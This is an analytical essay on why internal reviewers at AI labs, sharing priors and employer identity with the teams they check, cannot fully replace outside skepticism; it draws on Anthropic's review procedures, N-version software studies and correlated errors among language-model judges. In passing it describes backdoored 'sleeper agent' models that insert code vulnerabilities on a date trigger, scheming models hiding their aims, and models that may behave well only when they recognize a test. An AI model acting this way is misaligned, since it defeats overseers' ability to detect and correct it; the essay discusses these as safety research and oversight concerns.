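# Shared Priors and Employer Identity as Limits on Skepticism Inside an AI Lab

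## Why AI labs rely on critics on their own payroll

Companies that build advanced AI systems make claims about their safety, for example that a model will not help an amateur produce a pathogen, or that it is unlikely to sabotage the work its developers give it. In an academic field, strangers at other institutions would check such claims, but at an AI lab employees do much of the checking because few outsiders may see the confidential evidence. Internal reviewers are employees whose task is to find faults in other teams' work or safety claims.

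Even honest, diligent internal reviewers may overlook what their colleagues overlook. They often come from the same schools and training programs as the people they check, learned their trade in the same research culture, and believe in the same company. How much this matters depends on what the lab is trying to replace with internal review.

### Organized skepticism in an open field

The sociologist Robert Merton described the academic arrangement in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*, that listed four norms of science. One of them, organized skepticism, means that a scientific community tests every claim before accepting it, whoever made it. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to rival experts being able to check each other's results, not to scientists being unusually virtuous.

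Later research suggested that individual scientists were even less skeptical. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, reported in 1974 that many clung to their own hypotheses, and that their colleagues considered some of the most stubborn to be among the best scientists. A field can survive this because researchers also attack each other's ideas, and the claims that last are those nobody managed to refute.

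For researchers to catch one another's mistakes, several groups have to work on the same question, so that one group's oversight does not settle it. The groups need different employers, so that no single manager can stop the criticism, and they have to publish their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Researchers also have to benefit professionally from refuting a result. Suppose a team announces a technique for detecting AI models that deceive their users. A doctoral student elsewhere can try it on other models, find that it fails, and build a career on that finding without asking the team's permission.

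Another of Merton's norms is that findings belong to the whole community, and he called secrecy its antithesis. Organized skepticism depends on this norm because nobody can test a claim without access to its grounds.

### What secrecy removes

AI labs have reasons for withholding those grounds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions two: some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has responded by giving a few outside organizations deep access and letting them report their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

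That is a real opening, but the public still sees little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about it. Further readings by people with other assumptions would be most valuable for ambiguous evidence like this.

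The terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

Timing has also limited outside evaluators. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, itself an evaluator, argues that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and that testing the finished model reveals little about how staff respond to a warning.

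Secrecy therefore weakens each of the conditions that Merton's norm relies on. A few invited organizations check the work instead of an open-ended number of rival groups. Other researchers cannot repeat work whose methods they have not seen, and a doctoral student cannot build a reputation by refuting an argument whose decisive passages are redacted. A risk report is a lab's published argument about how much danger its models pose and why it thinks the danger is acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Most of the people who can check the whole argument are paid by the company that wrote it.

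### Internal review in practice

In early 2024, Anthropic also set up a team of internal critics, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger. *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024) introduces him as a former research fellow at MIRI, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI risk. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The team's mandate was to attack Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations and to show by experiment how they could fail. It would assess whether the company's commitments to pause or add safeguards, and the tests that trigger them, were good enough as a whole, but it would not run those tests itself. If Anthropic's plans were not going to work, the team was supposed to prove it. A serious attempt that found nothing very dangerous would give the company some reassurance, but no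 guarantee.

By autumn the team also had a place in the company's formal procedure. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes that procedure under the version of the policy then in force. One set of employees evaluated a new model and wrote a report on its capabilities. If those capabilities called for safeguards, employees wrote a second report on the safeguards. Hubinger's team, acting as a "second line of defense", then looked for flaws in both reports. After that, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the final decision.

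The team's other activity is research on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Just as a laboratory breeds mice with a disease to study it, the researchers deliberately produce AI models that misbehave. *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known case, described models that inserted vulnerabilities into computer code when they took the date to be the following year. The hidden behavior survived training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Hubinger gave two uses for these models. They can serve as test cases for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If nobody can build a convincing safety case, they can serve as concrete evidence for pausing.

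Anthropic has since replaced the rules Hubinger was describing. Its online version history lists a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and is still the newest version listed on the policy page, which was last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Anthropic then gathers internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or release. After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the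 internal feedback. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve a report when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that other developers create.

This lets the internal critics raise objections but not veto a decision. Their objections reach the board even if the chief executive disagrees, which is a meaningful protection, though the board usually hears them after the decision. Version 3.4 also doesn't specify which team does the work, so an outsider cannot tell from it who the critics are or whether Hubinger's group still leads them. A full outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers models above a high capability threshold and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, though the trust can ask for one in other cases.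 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes another internal opinion, in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment.

Other leading labs have relied more visibly on committees. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability went to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Companies have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,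 which Anthropic had signed by October 2026.

### A complaint about one team

In *evhub's Shortform*, his thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, Hubinger asked outsiders what his team might be missing and what, if anything, Anthropic should do differently. He described finding the company's safety mistakes as one of his team's core responsibilities.

Erik Jenner, one of those who answered, thought it plausible that the stress-testing team "won't really challenge core beliefs" underlying Anthropic's strategy. His forum profile now lists him as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, and an older profile lists him as a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley.

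His main example was *Sleeper Agents*, which showed that standard fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes a model's behavior, might not be enough to correct a scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its developers. But Anthropic's plans did not depend on fine-tuning. The company was already investing heavily in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It later reported that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could catch sleeper agents. Jenner was not sure whether to count that work as the stress-testing team's, and he doubted that the encouraging result would hold up on models built to resist the method. He thought a real challenge would expose serious limits in the interpretability methods themselves, or show that AI systems doing alignment research could make subtle mistakes that people systematically fail to catch.

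Jenner also suggested that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, write its own "risk cases" for the other side to rebut. If the red team only criticizes a safety case that others have written, the writers choose the framework and some considerations become harder to notice. The same objection applies to version 3.4 of the policy, where the critics comment on what the experts draft.

Hubinger had warned at the start of the thread that he would read every response but probably answer none, to avoid revealing anything private. Another commenter replied to Jenner's point and named a belief worth challenging. This person thought Anthropic acts as though models are quite unlikely to be scheming, perhaps 3%, and that strong evidence against that view might change the company's approach substantially.

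Jenner's comment is modest evidence. He called the team's work so far "really great", mainly for demonstrating problems to people outside the company, and he presented his criticism as a doubt about what the team would cover in future. He could judge only what the team had published. Its confidential reviews may have challenged the beliefs he listed, and if so, Hubinger could not easily have told him. Jenner also did not blame the reviewers' background or loyalties. A team might not examine a strategy because experiments on it are expensive or hard to design.

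### The argument in steps

The general claim offers an explanation for the pattern that Jenner suspected. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Internal reviewers resemble the teams they review, in training, research culture and beliefs about what can go wrong.
2. People who resemble each other in these ways tend to miss the same faults.
3. Employer identity, the degree to which employees count membership of the company as part of who they are, changes what reviewers look for and what they say.
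4. The outside field is more varied than the lab.
5. Therefore internal review cannot fully replace outside skepticism.

The first two premises depend on each other, because it does no harm for a reviewer to resemble the people under review unless the resemblance makes them miss the same things. The third could hold even for a reviewer with an unusual background, who after a few years at the company might come to see it as its other employees do. Another commenter in evhub's thread made roughly this point, saying that a workplace influences people in ways that are hard to track, even when they are sincerely trying to do what matters for safety. Hubinger himself has told readers to discount his opinion on such grounds: "I think Anthropic is very good, but I work at Anthropic".

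Conflict of interest is a separate problem. Reviewers who own shares in the company have a reason to play down faults they notice. The argument above would still apply to reviewers who own no shares, because it is about faults they never notice or don't think are worth raising.

Insiders may still do better than outsiders at some tasks. Anthropic pays members of the public to find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build an in-house method at least as good at this as all the participants combined, and it marked the goal as complete in October 2026. But a jailbreak either works or fails regardless of what the tester believes about the company, while judging whether a strategy rests on a mistaken assumption leaves more room for the reviewer's own assumptions to interfere.

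Without the fourth premise, the argument would give no reason to expect more from outsiders. More people would be looking, and they might be freer to speak, but they would tend to look in the same places. The commenter who worried about the influence of the workplace also doubted this premise. In that person's view, Anthropic has hired a large part of the AI safety field, weighted by competence, and some of the people it hasn't hired are very close to it in their thinking.

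## What shared priors are and why they weaken a second opinion

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but this is less likely if both start with the same idea of where the trouble lies. A prior is how probable a person thinks something is before seeing the evidence at hand. Reviewers share priors with the teams they review when both start with similar beliefs about what can go wrong and what needs checking. Even if those beliefs match only on the fault in question, the review is weaker. For example, two researchers who argue about how soon AI will outperform people may both assume that their tests measure the right thing.

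### Other reasons why two people miss the same fault

Suppose a team reports that its model never sabotaged code in a thousand test tasks, and an internal reviewer wrongly accepts the result. Shared priors are one possible explanation. The team and the reviewer may both think it very unlikely that the model can tell a test from real work, so neither asks whether the model behaved well because it recognized the test. Running another thousand tasks of the same kind would only make them more confident.

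The problem could instead lie in the evidence. If the logging software lost the transcripts in which sabotage occurred, even a reviewer with quite different beliefs would accept the result, and recovering the transcripts would solve the problem. Decision theorists have studied this case separately. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. The reviewer may also have copied a flaw in the team's method, such as using tasks too short for sabotage to achieve anything. In that case, the same reviewer might find the flaw by using longer tasks.

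These causes overlap, because people's priors influence which tests they run and which records they keep. An outsider who learns only that the reviewer agreed with the team cannot tell which cause explains the agreement, or whether both were simply right.

### How a prior changes the weight of a clue

Suppose two reviewers notice the same odd result, which is ten times more likely if the model has a certain hidden fault than if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, each should multiply their earlier odds of the fault by ten. The first reviewer gave the fault a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, so the new odds are 10 to 99, or about 9%. The second started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and ends at 10 to 9, or about 53%. If both investigate anything they consider more than 25% likely, only the second reviewer investigates, although both read the evidence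 correctly.

Any further reviewer who also started at 1% would let the result pass. The lab would then have many clean reviews that all rest on a judgment the reviewers made before they saw the result. The commenter who guessed that Anthropic puts the chance of a scheming model at perhaps 3% was worried about this kind of prior. The same clue would raise 3% to about 24%, just below the threshold in the example.

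Like-minded reviewers can do better if they pool what they find. For example, two reviewers might each start with a 1% probability that a fault exists, then each find an unrelated clue that is ten times more likely if it does. Together, the clues multiply the odds by a hundred and raise the probability to just over 50%. But one clue alone raises it only to about 9%, and a reviewer who stops there may never mention the clue.

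The higher prior isn't necessarily better. If the fault really occurs in one model out of a hundred, the reviewer with the 1% prior is right, and about nine in ten of the other reviewer's investigations will turn up nothing. But those investigations give the lab some chance of finding out if 1% is too low. If all its reviewers held the 1% prior, it would seldom collect the evidence that could correct them. Priors also affect what people look for before any clue appears, since people rarely build a test for something they consider absurd.

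### A hundred faults and two reviewers

Engineers worked out the mathematics of like-minded reviewers in the 1980s while studying software reliability. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of the same program, written by separate teams, and took a majority vote. The designers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that two would rarely fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the versions could not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never communicated.

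In their model every input has a difficulty, the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, carried the idea over to the search for faults. The difficulty of a fault, θ, is then the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses it. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that fault with probability θ². If p is the average of θ over all faults, then for a fault picked at random:

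P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If the reviewers' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a fault would be p², with no variance term. The variance is zero only when every fault is equally hard to find, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, one reviewer's miss suggests that the fault is hard to find and that a similar reviewer will probably miss it too.

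If a system has 100 faults and a lab's reviewers all find the same ten hard to spot, each reviewer might miss each of those ten with probability 0.9 and each of the other 90 with probability 0.1. On average, one reviewer then misses 9 hard faults and 9 easy ones, so p, the average chance of missing a fault, is 0.18. If the reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss about 3.2 faults on average (100 × 0.18²). Because they find the same faults hard, they both miss 9 (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01). A third like-minded reviewer reduces this only to about 7.4, because nearly all the remaining faults are hard ones. The ten hard faults are this lab's blind spot, meaning faults that a person or group is much less likely to find than their general skill would suggest.

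Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalized the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover teams that work in different ways and so find different things difficult. For reviewers A and B:

P(both miss) = p(A) × p(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance is positive when the two reviewers tend to find the same faults hard, and negative when faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second reviewer is as skilled as the first but has a different set of ten hard faults. On average, both reviewers miss 0.9 of the first reviewer's ten, 0.9 of the second's ten and 0.8 of the remaining 80. The total is 2.6 faults, fewer than if their misses were independent.

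| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if errors were independent | Faults that all of them miss, in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 18 |
| Two like-minded | 3.2 | 9 |
| Three like-minded | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Two with different hard faults | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The lab would need thirteen like-minded reviewers to do as well as that mixed pair. Even a much less skilled reviewer can add slightly more than a like-minded one, if they find different faults hard. Someone who misses their own ten hard faults nine times out of ten, and every other fault 45% of the time, would miss about half of all the faults alone. Together with the first reviewer, they would miss only 8.6, while the first reviewer and a far more skilled but like-minded colleague would miss 9. Adding the like-minded colleague still helps, since the first reviewer alone misses 18.

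The formula doesn't explain why the ten faults are hard to find. Reviewers may miss them because they all think such faults are improbable, and then someone with different priors could find them. Or the faults may be hard for anyone to find, like a hidden behavior that only one input in a billion triggers, and then changing the reviewer doesn't help. So correlated errors, which are mistakes that two people make on the same cases more often than chance would predict, don't prove that the two share priors. Correlated errors also distort any estimate of undiscovered faults that relies on the overlap between two reviewers' findings.

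Littlewood and his colleagues applied their theory to data from an earlier experiment, in which computer science students looked for 16 faults planted in two simulated railway signalling programs. Some students checked the code by reading it, and others tested how the program behaved. The average checker missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, they calculated that two checkers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, but a checker and a tester would both miss only 18.9%. If the checker's and tester's misses were independent, the figure for the mixed pair would be 20.6%. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers and 15% of the checkers, and another by 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers.

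The data set is small, with 27 checkers and 36 testers, and the advantage over independence came from only one of the two programs. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, though the mixed pair still did best. All the students had received the same basic instruction in signalling, so the variety came from the methods the researchers assigned. A lab could also assign different methods to its existing staff, but it would still have to think of the right ones, and shared priors may prevent it from thinking of some of them.

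### What a panel of similar experts is worth

Reviewers also make estimates, such as how likely a model is to sabotage its developers' work, and a decision maker may want to average several of them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all the experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r. Then n experts are worth

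n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from one expert to the next but leaves the errors they have in common. However many experts join, the panel is never worth more than 1/r. With a correlation of 0.3, five experts are worth 2.3 independent ones and twenty are worth 3.0, and the ceiling is 3.3. Someone who treats five approving estimates as five separate pieces of evidence would be counting the evidence more than twice over.

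Averaging reviewers' opinions is different from searching for faults. One expert with an unusual view barely moves the average of twenty, but a single reviewer who finds a real fault has found it for everyone. Correlation between reviewers' views weakens both methods, and a lab can lose the benefit of its most unusual reviewer just by taking a vote.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

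*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether people who work separately make the same mistakes. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already survived several million.

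Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such tests. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

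In one shared mistake, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is unreliable at limited numerical precision. In another, more than one programmer missed one of the two ways to tell from an angle that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson were confident that the specification had not caused the mistakes, because they had refined it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that typical human misconceptions may survive ordinary testing more often than random slips do.

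The students' institutions made little difference. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, and the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others. This supports the idea that people with similar training miss the same things, even when they come from different institutions. Twelve of the students already held a degree, in subjects from astronomy to management science, but more than half were still working on their first. All who described their background had taken courses in mathematics and computer science. An outside reviewer with the same professional education may differ from insiders only in having another employer.

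The result started a long dispute. The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the multi-version method, and his former students. They objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, the problem was small, the testing was inadequate, and a more disciplined study at Los Angeles had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They replied that the Los Angeles study had not tested whether the programs failed independently, which counting identical faults could not settle because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had since analyzed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

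That account comes from one side of the dispute, but later specialists accepted its main point. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field and concluded that the assumption that versions fail independently was untenable. They also thought that separately written versions clearly improve reliability, though there was no agreement on how much. Knight and Leveson's own figures show a large gain. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three on about 0.004%. Because failures were not independent, the extra versions helped less than their designers had assumed, but they still helped considerably.

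According to the review, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, human reviewers who keep their distance from a team may avoid absorbing its assumptions, but they also miss what its members could have told them.

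### When the reviewers are AI models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with this again. Models are also reviewing more work. Their errors are much easier to study than people's, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to dozens of models.

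Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to the summary in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the study covered more than 350 models, and the figure on one benchmark was about 60%. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so replacing a reviewer with a stronger model will not necessarily make the errors less alike.

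Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this kind of overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, coincidentally the same as for the like-minded reviewers in the 100-fault example. By the formula for correlated experts, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%.

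Kohli also checked whether the models failed together because people found the questions hard. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 7% of the shortfall. A finer measure explained more, but at least two thirds remained unexplained on every data set. The models also had tendencies in common, including a tendency to report contradictions where the annotators found none.

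All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At least one model was right on the other 949, so someone who looked into every dissenting answer would have had a chance to correct many errors that the majority vote let through. This would have taken a lot of work, because the models were divided between right and wrong answers on 659 items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong about 9% of the time.

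Adding more models helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes on the same type of task. Choosing the members differently worked better. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became slightly more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse, as measured by the number of independent human judges with a comparable spread of errors. As in the 100-fault example, a weaker reviewer can be the better addition.

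The evidence is less clear on how much a change of developer helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the errors of two judges correlated at 0.53 on average if they came from the same model family and at 0.34 if they did not. By the formula, a pair from one family is worth 1.3 independent judges and a mixed pair 1.5, a real but small gain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the statistic. Repeated runs of one model differed only by independent noise, so averaging them removes the noise but leaves the model's characteristic error.

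*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) measured priors directly by asking models to guess the coefficients in a statistical analysis, which describe how strongly each factor affects the outcome. The errors in the guesses of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96, although the comparison covered only 34 coefficients. The models tended to mix up a factor's overall association with the outcome and its association once the other factors are held constant. When the researchers removed the part of the error due to this confusion, the correlation between the models' errors fell on the real data sets whose factors were correlated with each other.

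People's errors are probably less correlated than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 at 0.2. Colleagues at one AI lab may be more alike than the members of an open forecasting crowd, but that doesn't mean their errors are as correlated as the models'.

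These findings apply when a lab has its own model review the company's safety assessment, as Anthropic does for its risk reports. If staff used the same model to run the analysis or draft the text, its later approval adds little, because it will tend to repeat its earlier errors. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgments before they see each other's. On this view, a rival company's model would be a better second reader, though the correlations between families suggest the improvement would be modest.

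If people did all the work on the assessment, the value of a model's second opinion depends on how far its errors overlap with theirs, and none of these studies measured that for safety arguments. Kohli's results suggest that models and people often make different mistakes, which would make a model a useful complement to human reviewers. But his study treated the human majority as correct by definition, so it could show people catching the models' mistakes but never the reverse. A company may also pass on some of its own assumptions when it trains its model. The lab can still make good use of the model's objections, because staff can check whether an objection is sound regardless of where it came from. But when the model raises no objection, they have no similar way to check whether it missed a fault that they missed too.

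## How hiring and research culture make a lab's staff think alike

Two like-minded reviewers together miss more faults than two who think differently, but this matters to an AI lab only if its reviewers start from the same beliefs as the teams they check. The best test would be a survey of both groups inside one company. Without one, the evidence for shared beliefs has to come from research on other organizations, what outsiders can learn about the labs' hiring, and one set of interviews.

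### Three filters on a workforce

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations become more uniform even if nobody plans it. According to his attraction-selection-attrition account, people apply to employers that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and employees leave if they turn out not to fit, so the staff can end up alike without anyone changing their mind.

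Modest filters in hiring and retention can combine to leave a lab with few doubters, even if no single step excludes them. Suppose qualified researchers are evenly divided on whether a lab's safety strategy can work. Believers are three times as likely as doubters to apply, and believers who apply are one and a half times as likely to get an offer. A few years later, 80% of the believers are still there, but only 60% of the doubters. Believers then outnumber doubters by six to one (3 × 1.5 × 0.8/0.6).

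In the main test of the theory, *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers at 142 US organizations. According to the summary in *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, the employer accounted for 24% of the variation in the managers' scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. Managers therefore somewhat resembled their colleagues, but about three quarters of the variation was between people at the same organization. Fox School of Business (2018) reports that a later study by In-Sue Oh, Brian Holtz, You Jin Kim and two co-authors found that organizations grow more homogeneous over time.

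Other results are weaker. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* also describes a new test on 2,745 managers at 165 European organizations. Personality again differed between employers, but agreement within organizations was only 10% to 39%, compared with 56% to 68% within countries. Small samples may explain part of this gap, because the average organization supplied fewer than 17 managers and agreement is harder to establish in a small group. Studies of attraction or attrition alone also found little support for the theory. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organizations, and the two groups differed in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stays and found no support.

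These studies mostly concern personality, and a manager's extraversion is no guide to whether that manager thinks an AI model can recognize a test. But Schneider meant his account to cover values and attitudes too. It may fit AI labs better than the average company because applicants often have opinions about the employer's purpose before they apply.

### Where AI labs find their staff

Sought-after researchers choose between labs partly based on their beliefs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists their considerations as money, computing power, the company's prospects, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly and in line with the researcher's own views. Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some prominent engineers, according to Fortune (2025). One well-known recruit, Jan Leike, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and accused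 OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

OpenAI also uses its mission to recruit. OpenAI's *Joaquin at the Forum* reports a talk in which the company's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, said that the mission attracts candidates and that "people want to work with like-minded people". He was describing a willingness to jump into the unknown, which isn't the same as a shared view of the risks. But someone who thinks no company should build AI systems like OpenAI's is unlikely to find that appealing.

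A company that appeals to people who worry about AI may employ many who are eager to find dangerous faults, so this kind of attraction doesn't necessarily make a lab complacent. But these employees are likely to share the belief that working at a leading lab is a good response to the danger. That belief depends on several others, such as the belief that the lab's methods can keep up with its models.

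Many safety researchers also pass through the same training. MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had trained 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its summer 2026 program. About 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at organizations that evaluate those labs. The program is expanding to three fellowships a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

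An analysis of that summer's admissions by MATS shows how a selection rule can favor familiar backgrounds. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. In the track for experimental research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills. The program multiplied that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' projects, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 80 points on every component would score 80 with a directly relevant background and 64 with a distant one. The rule makes sense for a 12-week program, but it works against the people most likely to have different blind spots.

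MATS also reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of having each mentor's group do its own review. Language models screened applicants and graded their materials, and mentors then ranked the about 600 people on the experimental track who reached the final stage. If the models consistently undervalued some kind of applicant, none of the mentors would get to consider those people.

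Mentors remain influential after the program ends. In a voluntary survey that 123 alumni answered in 2025, 32 said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. A mentor who works at a lab can help choose a young researcher, train them and later recommend them to an employer. The survey doesn't show that fellows adopt their mentors' opinions, and mentors at different organizations may disagree a good deal.

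The labs also recruit from one another. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). A recruit from a rival has seen other methods and may question things that longer-serving colleagues take for granted. But if a few companies keep exchanging staff, those companies are likely to become more alike.

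Departures probably filter staff more at some labs than at others. Zeki found that DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in early 2023. The ratio in 2025 was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. With so few people leaving, attrition can have done little to narrow the range of views among Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Hiring matters far more, because their number has grown by an average of 152% a year, and at that rate about three in five would have joined within the past year.

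DeepMind is a clearer example of people leaving because the organization no longer suits them. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google. If those who prefer open-ended science leave, the remaining staff will probably be more comfortable with commercial priorities. But current and former employees also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so many of the departures may be weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.

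### Learning what counts as a problem

Newcomers who arrive with different beliefs may lose them through socialization, the process by which members learn a group's habits and assumptions. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) names socialization and selection as reasons why members of decision-making groups often hold similar opinions.

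At an AI lab, much of this learning happens through ordinary work. New employees run the benchmarks their colleagues already use, read internal documents about earlier models, and work from an accepted list of threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might cause harm. This gives them a starting point, but it makes some questions much easier to ask than others. If a lab's main threat model is a system that plants vulnerabilities in code, its engineers will have built tools to search code for sabotage. A reviewer who worries instead that the system gives subtly bad advice about which research to pursue would have to build a way to measure that, and then explain to a busy colleague why it was worth the time.

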